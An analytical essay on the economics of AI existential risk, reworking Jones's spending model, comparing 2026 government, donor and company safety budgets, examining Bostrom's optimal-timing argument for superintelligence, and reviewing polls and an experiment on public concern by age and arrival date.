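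Correcting the units raises the risk at which large spending becomes worthwhile. If spending a year's GDP can halve the removable risk, as in the baseline, the first dollar is worth spending once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the lower of the two median answers that Jones cites from a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the corrected model still justifies spending about 8% of GDP a year for a decade.

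In the corrected model, the first dollar yields roughly twice the benefit when the danger is 5 years away as when it is 20 years away, because people have more of their lives left to lose and discount the loss less. A shorter timeline therefore strengthens the selfish case for spending, as the intergenerational explanation predicts. But a factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty about how large the risk is and how much spending can reduce it.

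### How far money lowers the risk

Nobody has measured how much a given sum reduces the chance of catastrophe from AI. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of a 0.1-percentage-point reduction with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge set of worlds that all fit the present evidence and judge that their programme would avert a global catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. Jones assumes a value for ξ and varies it from 0 to 0.99.

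Shulman and Thornley assume that each dollar reduces risk over 20 times as much as in Jones's baseline, where $400 billion (about 1.3% of a year's US GDP) would cut the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Some of this difference is reasonable, since their programme covers three dangers and can use the best measures against each. If spending on AI risk were as effective as they assume, even the corrected version of Jones's model would justify spending about 1.3% of GDP a year. His recommendation of at least 1% could therefore be right, but his baseline does not support it.

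Small budgets are easier to defend than large ones. The first few billion dollars can go to the most promising research and the people best able to do it, while a programme that took a tenth of GDP would soon run out of both. Jones's formula barely reflects this, because in it the first $100 billion removes only slightly more risk than the second. In his slides, he calls it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, or a third of 1% of GDP. At $10 million a life, that sum pays for itself if it lowers every American's risk of death by 3 in 100,000. His baseline implies a cut of only about 1 in 100,000, but it may well understate the effect of the first $100 billion.

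It is also unclear what the money would buy. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, contrasts AI with Covid-19, where both the deaths and the costs of preventing them were well defined. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how companies develop AI. Much of the cost would then be slower progress, which is not included in safety budgets or in either calculation.

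Lashkari also asks whether a society should average over probabilities it does not know. It could instead choose the policy that does best in the worst plausible case. This rule favours spending more if only the size of the danger is uncertain. But if one plausible case is that safety research achieves nothing, the worst outcome is to pay for it and die anyway, so the rule favours spending nothing. Even a very cautious society therefore needs evidence about whether the research works.

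### Whether job risks can price extinction

The value of a statistical life is estimated from wage studies of risks of around 1 in 10,000 a year, and people cannot keep paying in proportion as the risk grows. At $10 million a life, a person would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk, which is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP. Multiplying a large risk by the standard value can therefore overstate what people would pay, though Jones's model partly allows for this by making each further sacrifice of consumption hurt more. The problem hardly affects Shulman and Thornley's calculation, because their programme lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 20,000 a year, close to the size of the risks in the wage studies.

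Extinction also differs from a fatal accident because a worker who takes a dangerous job expects family and friends to outlive him. People might pay more to avoid a death that also takes their children, or less because nobody would be left to grieve. Shulman and Thornley expect people to pay more, noting that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have both recommended a higher value for preventing deaths from cancer than from accidents, since cancer is a worse way to die. But that evidence concerns how unpleasant a death is, so it does not show what people would pay to avoid everyone dying at once.

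Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a different method and get much larger sums. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) They ask what share of consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year, forever, to remove the risk entirely. If AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3%, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Even when the chance of immediate extinction is 1%, with a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10% in every case they consider.

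This planner counts welfare into the indefinite future, so the sums go beyond the self-interest of people now alive. A rough way to exclude later generations is to add each person's yearly chance of dying to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 5% instead of 3%, the planner would still give up 81% of consumption to remove the 10% risk and 18% to remove the two 1% risks. These figures stay high because the model assumes that survivors become enormously rich, so they have more to lose, and because it places a high value on a year of life today. Judging by the results, that value is nearly 11 times a year's consumption, while Jones's $10 million implies about 4.5 times. Like any willingness to pay, the figures set a ceiling on what protection could be worth but don't show that anyone can supply it for less.

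Actual government spending suggests a much lower value per life. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) compares AI with asteroids, which also threaten everyone at once. She generously puts US spending on asteroid defence over about a decade at $3 billion and guesses that it halved the risk. That works out at about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses. Her calculation treats an asteroid that destroys a single American city as if it killed the whole country. Excluding those smaller strikes raises the figure to about $1.2 million, still far below Jones's.

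A low figure need not mean that people place a low value on surviving. Saving a life for $0.75 million may be a bargain, and stopping there shows a low valuation only if more money would have saved more lives just as cheaply. Chevalier herself suggests that the public may find such small probabilities hard to judge. If so, the spending reflects the same neglect that the value of a statistical life is supposed to expose, and treating that spending as the correct price would be circular.

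Still, the asteroid figure of $0.75 million a life is a useful stress test. At that value, Shulman and Thornley's 0.1-point cut in risk would be worth only about $55 billion to Americans now alive, and the $400 billion programme would cost more than it was worth even at the 0.5 points they think more likely. The $10 billion for AI could still be justified, but it would have to remove a little under 2% of the risk that Ord's estimate implies for the decade.

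## What is spent, and how much of the shortfall future generations can explain

Governments and donors will spend roughly $2 billion in 2026 on preventing an AI catastrophe, nearly all of it from donors. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the world spent about $9 million in 2017. Shulman and Thornley's figure of less than $100 million a year is out of date, and the total now exceeds the $1 billion a year that their programme sets aside for AI. But they were arguing about what the US government should do for its own citizens, and the US centre that tests advanced AI gets 1% of that $1 billion.

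### Government institutes

The US centre belongs to the Commerce Department and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, or about 3 cents per American. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise funding. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

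Britain spends far more. The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year (about $89 million) and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion, but that belongs to a national programme with many other users, and including it would inflate the institute's budget many times over. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is $161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, it would raise the annual budget by about 60%. The same package includes £165 million for using AI against biological threats, which could be counted as either AI safety or pandemic defence.

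Since 2 August, the European Union's AI Office has had the power to demand documents from the leading AI companies, test their models and fine them up to 3% of global turnover. The unit that evaluates the models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Even at $250,000 per person, it would cost only $9 million a year. But a regulator's budget understates what a society spends on safety, because the companies pay for most of the testing and paperwork that the rules require.

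### Donors

The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what eleven funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave $400 million in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, expects to increase its giving from $60 million to $350 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025 and expects to give $250 million in 2026.

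The 2026 total is uncertain. The Longview figure assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. The OpenAI Foundation had made $130 million in grants by the summer, but its AI programme also covers cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The total could also be too low, because Coefficient's $400 million counts only the grants it made public.

Some money also appears twice. The bulletin warns that one funder may give through another, and adding up institutes, donors and companies makes the double counting worse. Britain's Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend, has over £27 million. That sum includes government money, £5.6 million from OpenAI and a contribution from Microsoft, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Adding what research groups receive to what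 funders give would count the same money again. Grant totals also leave out political donations. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports a surge in these donations before the midterm elections.

These differences in coverage make it hard to measure growth from one year to the next. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), puts worldwide spending in 2024 at just over $100 million. A rise to $550 million in one year would be a fivefold increase, but Longview, one of the fastest-growing funders, only a little more than doubled its giving, so the 2024 figure probably covers less than the $550 million figure does.

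### Safety work inside AI companies

Anthropic has published enough to allow a rough estimate of its own safety work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their computing power, or compute. Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

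The dollar value of the 6% depends on what the research compute costs. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. Much of that goes to serving customers. If half goes to research and development, safety work uses about $1.2 billion of compute a year. The upper limit, if all of it went to research and development, is $2.4 billion. Salaries would add to these figures. One company's safety work may therefore cost more than twice what all the donors in the bulletin gave in 2025.

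Deciding how much of it to count is harder. Training a model to follow instructions and not to deceive its users may lower the risk of catastrophe, but it also makes the model easier to sell, so a company with no interest in preventing catastrophe would still pay for much of it. Only the part that goes beyond what customers reward counts as a contribution to the public good, and outsiders can't currently separate the two. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus for the company's stock market listing that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Companies write prospectuses to reassure investors, so this one may not be a fair guide to what Anthropic does, but it does suggest which kind of safety work investors will support.

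### The size of the gap

Jones recommends spending at least 1% of GDP, or about $310 billion a year for the United States. This is a reasonable benchmark because even the corrected version of his model supports it under Shulman and Thornley's assumption about effectiveness.

| Spending | Amount per year | Multiple needed to reach 1% of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISSI) | $10 million | 31,000 |
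| UK AI Security Institute, before the increase | $89 million | 3,500 |
| Donors, 2025 | $550 million | 560 |
| Donors, 2026 (expected) | $1.8 billion | 170 |
| Safety compute at Anthropic (rough estimate) | $1.2 billion | 260 |
| Big technology companies' capital spending on AI, 2025 | $250–280 billion | 1.1–1.2 |

The last row comes from *Pre-TAI Capital Deployment*, which projects $250–400 billion a year for 2026–2028. The projection may be low, because Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic alone has compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. In 2025 the big technology companies invested about $400 in AI for every $1 that governments and donors spent on making it safe.

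Impatient_Longtermist calculated that Jones's recommendations were 3,000 to 15,000 times the 2024 total. The upper figure should have been about 23,000, because 8% of GDP was about $2.3 trillion, not $1.5 trillion. With the 2026 total, the multiple falls to about 160 for 1% of GDP and is about 2,600 for Jones's published optimum of 15.8%.

### How much the unborn can explain

Disregard for the unborn can explain only the part of the shortfall that lies above the level of spending that suits the living. Jones's published results make that part look small. He adds one future generation as large as the present population and values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a typical adult today. The best spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, less than double. (Jones describes this as tripling the value at stake. His answer implies a factor of about 3.7, because only the living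 grow ten years older before the danger arrives.)

If counting future generations made the value at stake a thousand times larger, a case Jones did not try, his equation would put optimal spending at 77.5% of GDP, about five times the selfish optimum. The increase is no larger because returns diminish quickly. In his baseline, spending a year's GDP halves the removable risk, and after that another dollar does only half as much good. The value at stake therefore has to double to justify spending one more year's GDP, which over a decade is ten percentage points a year. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, but each adds less spending than the one before because people have less consumption left to give up. Since spending can never exceed 100% of GDP, counting future generations can raise the baseline optimum by a factor of 6.3 at most. Actual spending is lower than the selfish optimum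 by a factor of 2,600.

That ceiling comes from a selfish optimum that is far too high. In the corrected model, future people can explain much more of the shortfall in some cases and hardly any more in others.

| Version of the model | Counting the living only | Adding one future generation | Value at stake × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, uncorrected | 15.8% | 29.5% | 77.5% |
| Corrected, 1% risk | 0% | 4.9% | 60% |
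| Corrected, 5% risk | 8.3% | 22% | 73% |
| Corrected, 1% risk, spending as effective as Shulman and Thornley assume | 1.3% | 2.1% | 5.3% |

*Best spending per year as a share of GDP. The first two figures in the top row are Jones's own, and the others follow from his equation.*

In the second row, nothing is spent only because future generations are disregarded. Protection costs more than it is worth to the living, but counting a single future generation is enough to justify spending 5% of GDP. Even Jones's uncorrected simulations include many such cases. Spending nothing is best in 33.1% of the simulations when only the living count and in 15.0% when one future generation also counts, so in about 18% of them, spending is justified only if that generation counts. Counting it also raises average optimal spending from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP.

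In the bottom row, by contrast, money lowers the risk cheaply, so people alive today have good reason to spend 1.3% of GDP for their own sake, about 200 times what governments and donors spend now. Raising the value at stake a thousandfold makes the best share of GDP only four times larger, because spending 1.3% already removes most of the risk that money can remove. Even a millionfold increase, which is closer to Bostrom's view of the future, raises the best share to only about 9%.

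Future people therefore matter most to the decision when protection is expensive relative to the risk it removes. They should matter least for the first few billion dollars, which do the most good. The US government has not spent even that much, and disregard for future people is a poor explanation unless the early spending would be nearly useless or the risk is much lower than most estimates.

Measuring the shortfall in dollars leads to a different conclusion. In Jones's published baseline with a thousandfold value, society underspends by about 77.5% of GDP a year, and four fifths of that shortfall lies above the selfish optimum. Both descriptions are correct. The dollar measure shows how much more an ideal society would spend, while the ratio is relevant to why actual spending is so close to zero.

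The pattern of funding gives the intergenerational explanation some support. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gives to support the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, and donors together will give about seventeen times as much in 2026 as the three government bodies spend. People who care about the distant future seem more willing to pay than officials who answer to present voters. But a donor's decision also doesn't depend on elections or on what other countries do, so other explanations fit the difference equally well.

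### Whether the field could use more money

A crash programme with a budget of $310 billion would soon run out of people to hire. The UK institute's whole budget comes to at most about $890,000 a year for each member of its technical staff. At that rate, 1% of US GDP would pay for about 350,000 such people, over three thousand times as many as the institute has. Experienced researchers take years to train, so the programme would probably bid up the salaries of existing researchers before it produced many new ones.

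Funders are also short of staff to give the money away. Those in the bulletin have about 110 people working on AI safety grants, who will each have to place an average of about $16 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has two people to distribute an expected $250 million. Coefficient made 226 public grants in 2025, averaging $1.8 million, and would need more than 550 grants of that size to spend $1 billion. It could make larger grants, and some recipients can clearly grow. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured commitments of over $30 million in 2025 to expand its work, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

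These limits are a strong reason not to spend 1% of GDP at once, but they do little to justify spending only $10 million. The US centre could grow eightfold and still be no larger than its British counterpart. The limit on staff may also loosen as AI does more of the research. Doubling Anthropic's safety compute from 6% to 12% of its research compute would cost about $1.2 billion more a year on the estimate above, and it would need far fewer than twice as many researchers. Someone would still have to check the results, which could become the new bottleneck.

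A safety budget may not show what other uses of compute lose when more goes to safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable. A regulator can take extra safety compute from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which delays new models and gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives. In the model, taking compute from customers early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the assumed risk of full-speed development. The best policy Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

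If those numbers are right, society could get most of the available safety without delaying AI. But they depend on assumptions about how fast safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured, and the remaining 51% chance of catastrophe is still high. Anyone who finds that risk intolerable will want to slow development as well.

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies in September to slow the improvement of their models so that safety measures could catch up, while Anthropic was improving its own models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus commits Anthropic to letting outside evaluators in but makes the rest of the plan depend on the whole industry joining. Insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar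 AI safety paradox*, that the race between companies and countries may be incompatible with safety.

The sums at stake help to explain why. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. If a slowdown had kept revenue at the previous quarter's level, the company would have taken in about $5.2 billion less over three months, nearly three times what the donors expect to give in all of 2026. Lost revenue overstates the loss to society, since some customers would have bought from a rival or spent the money on something else. But it also leaves out any benefit to customers beyond the price they paid.

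## The same people also stand to gain from fast AI

The gains from fast AI go well beyond the products people buy today. If AI leads to cures for cancer, heart disease or ageing, a short timeline helps people who would otherwise have died before the cures arrived. A voter who thinks only of herself therefore has a reason to want AI early as well as a reason to fear it. Which reason is stronger depends on her age, her health and how much longer she could expect to live if all went well.

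### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom did much to make the case for future generations, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) he leaves them out and considers when people now alive should want superintelligence, roughly AI that far surpasses human abilities. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else will eventually die too unless medicine changes radically.

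He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine would lower everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

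(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the 1,400 would become 60 and the threshold would fall to 33%.

The 97% threshold also holds only if people value a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year in Bostrom's formulas, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years and the 40 years about 18, which lowers the threshold to 44%. If life after the launch is twice as good as life today, the threshold at the same discount rate rises to 72%.

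### When to launch

Hardly anyone has to choose between now and never, since people could also launch later, when the technology is safer. Bostrom therefore adds a yearly rate of safety progress, r, which lowers the current risk of disaster, p. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, another year's wait is worthwhile as long as

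p × (m₀ + r) > m₀ − m₁

Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 19%. So even on his assumptions, 97% is the wrong figure to use in arguing against a delay that makes AI safer.

| Risk if launched today | 1% safety progress a year | 10% progress | 50% progress | 10% progress, 3% discounting | 10% progress, 3% discounting, life twice as good |
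|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 11.3 | 6.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 11.1 |

*Best number of years to wait, calculated from Bostrom's formulas.*

If safety work progresses very slowly, an early launch is better unless the risk is extreme, because waiting does little to reduce the risk. The wait is also short when safety work progresses very quickly, because it is soon done. Discounting the future lengthens the wait, since the extra centuries of life count for less, while a better quality of life after the launch shortens it. Bostrom also considers people who value each additional year of life less than the one before, which makes them somewhat more cautious.

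These waits are probably too short. Bostrom gives everyone the same yearly risk of death whatever their age, and to get an average of 40 remaining years he has to set that risk at 2.5%. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but at the current 170,000 a day, only 62 million people die each year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. In his model, 22% of the people now alive die within ten years, more than three times the share that Shulman and Thornley expect for Americans.

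The simple population used earlier, in which everyone dies at 80, comes closer, with 1.25% dying in the first year. With 10% safety progress and no discounting, people in that population should wait about six years if the risk today is 20%, compared with eight months in Bostrom's version. If the risk is 50%, they should wait nearly 14 years, compared with nine in his.

### Why he favours a late pause

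Safety research may also speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and guess how far their results will carry over. Bostrom assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several slower years, and very little progress after that.

A year's delay leads to about the same number of deaths whenever it happens, so the best time to pause is when pausing makes AI safer fastest. In Bostrom's basic model, when the risk is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if research removes at least 9% of that risk during the year. When the risk is 5%, research has to remove at least 37% of it. Progress that fast may be possible just after AGI arrives, but it is unlikely to last, so in many of his scenarios the best pause lasts from a few months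 to a few years. If people can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best policy is often what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means speeding up to reach AGI and then pausing.

The advice depends on the assumed burst of progress. It also requires companies to pause when they have a very valuable system and rivals close behind. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developers are only a few months apart, which leaves little time for one of them to pause alone. He is also wary of pauses imposed by governments, and lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, development could move to less careful countries, or a temporary ban could become permanent.

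### Longer lives and the risk worth taking

Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion about longer lives two years earlier. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) considers an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. In the 2023 working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), a planner can keep consumption growth at 2% a year or raise it to 10% by accepting a one-off risk of extinction.

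Wealth alone does not justify much risk. A year of life today is worth about six times a year's consumption. In one of Jones's standard cases, welfare is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become, because extra consumption adds less and less. The planner then accepts a risk of at most 4.9% for 10% growth, and at most 7.1% even for immediate infinite consumption. If extra consumption loses its value faster, the limit for 10% growth is 1.9%.

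But if AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, those two limits for 10% growth rise from 4.9% to 29.0% and from 1.9% to 26.5%. Most of the increase comes from the planner's discount rate, which is 1% a year plus the death rate and so falls from 2% to 1.5%. That makes the future a third more valuable, which is enough to justify a 25% risk even if nobody gets richer. If people discount the future very little, the tolerable risk rises above 90%.

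Like Bostrom's opening model, this one leaves out the option of waiting for safer AI, which Jones notes might be better. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added a six-month pause to a version in which AI brings growth but no health benefits. The pause was worthwhile only if extra consumption kept much of its value as people grew richer, and even then it required a low discount rate or a 10% cut in the yearly risk.

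### The old and the young

The case for speed is strongest for people who may not live to see a later launch. Under Bostrom's rule, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year should want to launch once the risk has fallen to 48%, if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring, so she loses no life expectancy by waiting another year. She should wait as long as research is making the launch safer. Her only reasons to hurry are impatience for a better life and the approach of old age.

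Young people also lose the most if the launch goes wrong. In the simple population, a 20-year-old would lose 60 years of life and a 70-year-old only 10. Suppose AI adds 20 years to each of their lives, and the choice is between launching now and never. The 20-year-old should accept a risk of up to 25%, and the 70-year-old up to 67%. If AI adds many centuries, these limits are almost the same, because both people have far more to gain than to lose.

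Poverty and illness have an effect similar to that of age. Bostrom argues that people whose lives are going badly have less to lose and more to gain, and Jones finds that people on low incomes should accept more risk in return for growth. Bostrom adds that a government giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore want an earlier launch. It should want a later one if 70 years is a full life and further years add little, but Bostrom rejects that view because it is based on the poor health that now comes with old age.

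### What the calculation leaves out

The case for speed relies heavily on superintelligence being the only way to live much longer. Ordinary medical research or weaker AI might slow ageing first. Bostrom agrees that it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. But he treats such a breakthrough as a separate scenario and does not estimate its probability. Any real chance of one within the next few decades gives younger people a reason to wait.

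In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that a superintelligence under human control could probably extend life enormously. He objects mainly that Bostrom measures people's well-being and ignores most of their other preferences. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey showing whether people would accept that trade.

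Many people want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue, and both are reasons to wait. Bostrom expects concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, because grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents' sake. That is doubtful when one has much more to lose than the other. Suppose AI would add 20 years to each life. A 70-year-old with 10 years left would then have 30, and if he considered only himself, he should accept a risk of up to 67%. If he cares equally about a 10-year-old grandchild, they have 80 years left between them, or 120 with AI, and the risk he should accept falls to 33%.

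The wish for humanity to survive can matter even more. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, people who care only about their own lifespan should wait eight months. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to improve humanity's chances, they could wait almost 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%.

Bostrom's and Jones's models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. A selfish individual who does not know whether she would be among that 10% faces the same risk of death either way. Jones notes that many people do not see the two as equivalent, which could justify more caution.

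Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In reply to a similar complaint, Bostrom said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but still benefits from an analysis of the risks. This answers the charge that the calculation is useless, but it does not give anyone the right to act on the result. A company that builds superintelligence makes the decision for all eight billion people.

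Häggström also accuses Bostrom of arguing for speed in a way that always lets him say he was only exploring one point of view. The paper does say that it considers only existing people and does not by itself support any particular policy. Bostrom told critics that he would not endorse this perspective all things considered, but thought it worth studying as part of a more plausible view. He also conceded that people would probably quote the paper without its caveats. The abstract makes that easy, because it opens by asserting the comparison with surgery and only then says whose interests the paper counts.

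### Delaying AI and paying for safety

Selfish people can disagree about whether to delay AI and still agree that it should be made safer. If the launch date is fixed, a lower risk of disaster is better for everyone who will be alive on that date. An 85-year-old who expects to die before then gains little from a safer launch, but isn't worse off for it.

The possible gains from AI also make safety more valuable. On Bostrom's figures, lowering the risk at launch by one percentage point adds 14 years to the life expectancy of everyone alive at the time. If AI did nothing to lengthen life, the same reduction would add less than five months. Even with 3% discounting, the longer lifespan makes the reduction worth nearly twice as much. Shulman and Thornley's calculation and Jones's spending model both value lives at their present length, so they leave out this effect. In slides from July 2025,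 Jones sees no conflict between accepting a 25% risk to halve the death rate and his claim that even selfish people spend too little on AI safety.

Faster safety research can also bring the launch forward. For example, a launch today might have a 50% chance of disaster. If research cuts that risk by 10% a year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is just over nine years, when the risk is 19%. If research cuts it by 50% a year, the best wait is under four years, when the risk is about 3%. With the faster research, the old and sick get their medicine sooner and the young face a much smaller danger.

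In practice the two questions overlap, since some safety measures, such as long tests before release, also slow AI down. Older people might reasonably oppose such measures. But apart from its cost, they have no selfish reason to oppose safety research that doesn't delay the launch, so the prospect of longer lives is a weak explanation for why governments spend so little on it.

### Whether voters reason this way

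If voters thought as Bostrom's model assumes, older people would be keener on fast AI than younger people. American attitudes to AI in general lean that way. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found in June that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise in concern since 2021 came in the first two years, but concern is still rising among younger adults. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that adults under 30 are also the most likely to expect AI to harm society and themselves.

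*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports a daily survey that asked 8,551 American adults between April 2024 and May 2026 whether they supported further development of AI, on a seven-point scale. Over the whole period, support was only 0.04 points higher for each extra decade of age, but it fell faster among younger people, so the age gap widened. If the trend was steady, 70-year-olds were roughly 0.7 points more supportive than 20-year-olds by the end. The respondents were paid online volunteers, and fewer than 5% were 65 or older, so the survey's evidence is weakest for the people who should gain most from fast AI.

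Other polls show a less regular pattern. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026) found that 60% of people aged 18–24 chose a statement about AI's risks over one about its benefits, compared with 37% of those aged 25–34 and 53% of those aged 70 and over. Remaining years of life cannot explain why people aged 25–34 are so much more optimistic than both the youngest and the oldest group.

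Questions about speed are a closer test of the prediction that the oldest people would be the most eager for fast AI, and it fails in two polls. In a poll covered by Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was advancing too quickly, more than in any other age group. Pew found almost no difference by age, with 61–65% of every group saying the same, according to The Washington Stand (2026).

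Fear of losing jobs probably explains more of young people's wariness than fear of extinction does. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) found that young adults were more likely than older ones to expect economic gains for everyone, but also more likely to fear that AI would replace jobs they depend on. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic about AI and jobs. Retired people have no jobs to lose, so they can be calmer about AI even if they have never considered whether it might help them live longer.

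Young people do worry more about extinction. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, compared with 29% of people aged 65 and over. But 30% of the under-30s also thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years, compared with 13% of the oldest group. Both figures are a little over twice as high for the young, so the difference in concern may reflect what people believe about the danger more than how many years they have left.

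Bostrom warns that what people say they want may not match their narrow self-interest. They may disagree about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be after it arrives, and an old person with a grandchild may prefer to wait. Many older voters may also never have considered that AI could lengthen their own lives. If companies start promising this, the age pattern in these polls could change.

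## Whether earlier arrival dates make people more concerned

Polls cannot show whether expecting AI soon makes people worry more, because people who expect it soon may also follow the news more closely or trust technology companies less. An experiment can separate these influences by giving people different arrival dates at random and comparing their reactions. If people are calm because the danger seems distant, those given the earliest date should worry most.

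### The same forecast with three dates

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment of this kind in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected transformative AI to replace workers in jobs from software engineering to nursing. Each of these groups read a different arrival date, either 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group got no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's, and rated their worry about losing work. They also gave their views on policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

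Earlier arrival dates generally raised neither worry about job loss nor support for any of these three policies, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Taken together, the three forecasts slightly raised concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences. UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), says people were slightly more anxious after reading the earlier dates. However, only the 2060 forecast raised worry by a statistically significant amount.

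With about 610 people in each group, a comparison between two dates had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers. Menon and Zhang can therefore rule out a large effect but could easily have missed a small one. The result for 2060 doesn't show that a distant date worries people more than a near one, since the gap between the groups may be due to chance. Still, it fits poorly with the view that people worry out of self-interest, because nearly everyone who was over 30 in 2024 will have reached retirement age by 2060 and will no longer have a job to lose to AI.

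The effect was probably weak because readers did not believe the dates. Their own estimates of when AI would take people's jobs barely moved, and Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". They suggest that 2060 may have worried people more because it sounded more credible. But if the group that read 2026 and the group that read 2060 ended up expecting nearly the same date, they should be about equally worried, even if worry depends entirely on the date people expect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that announcing a near date does not alarm people, but much weaker evidence about how they would react if they believed it.

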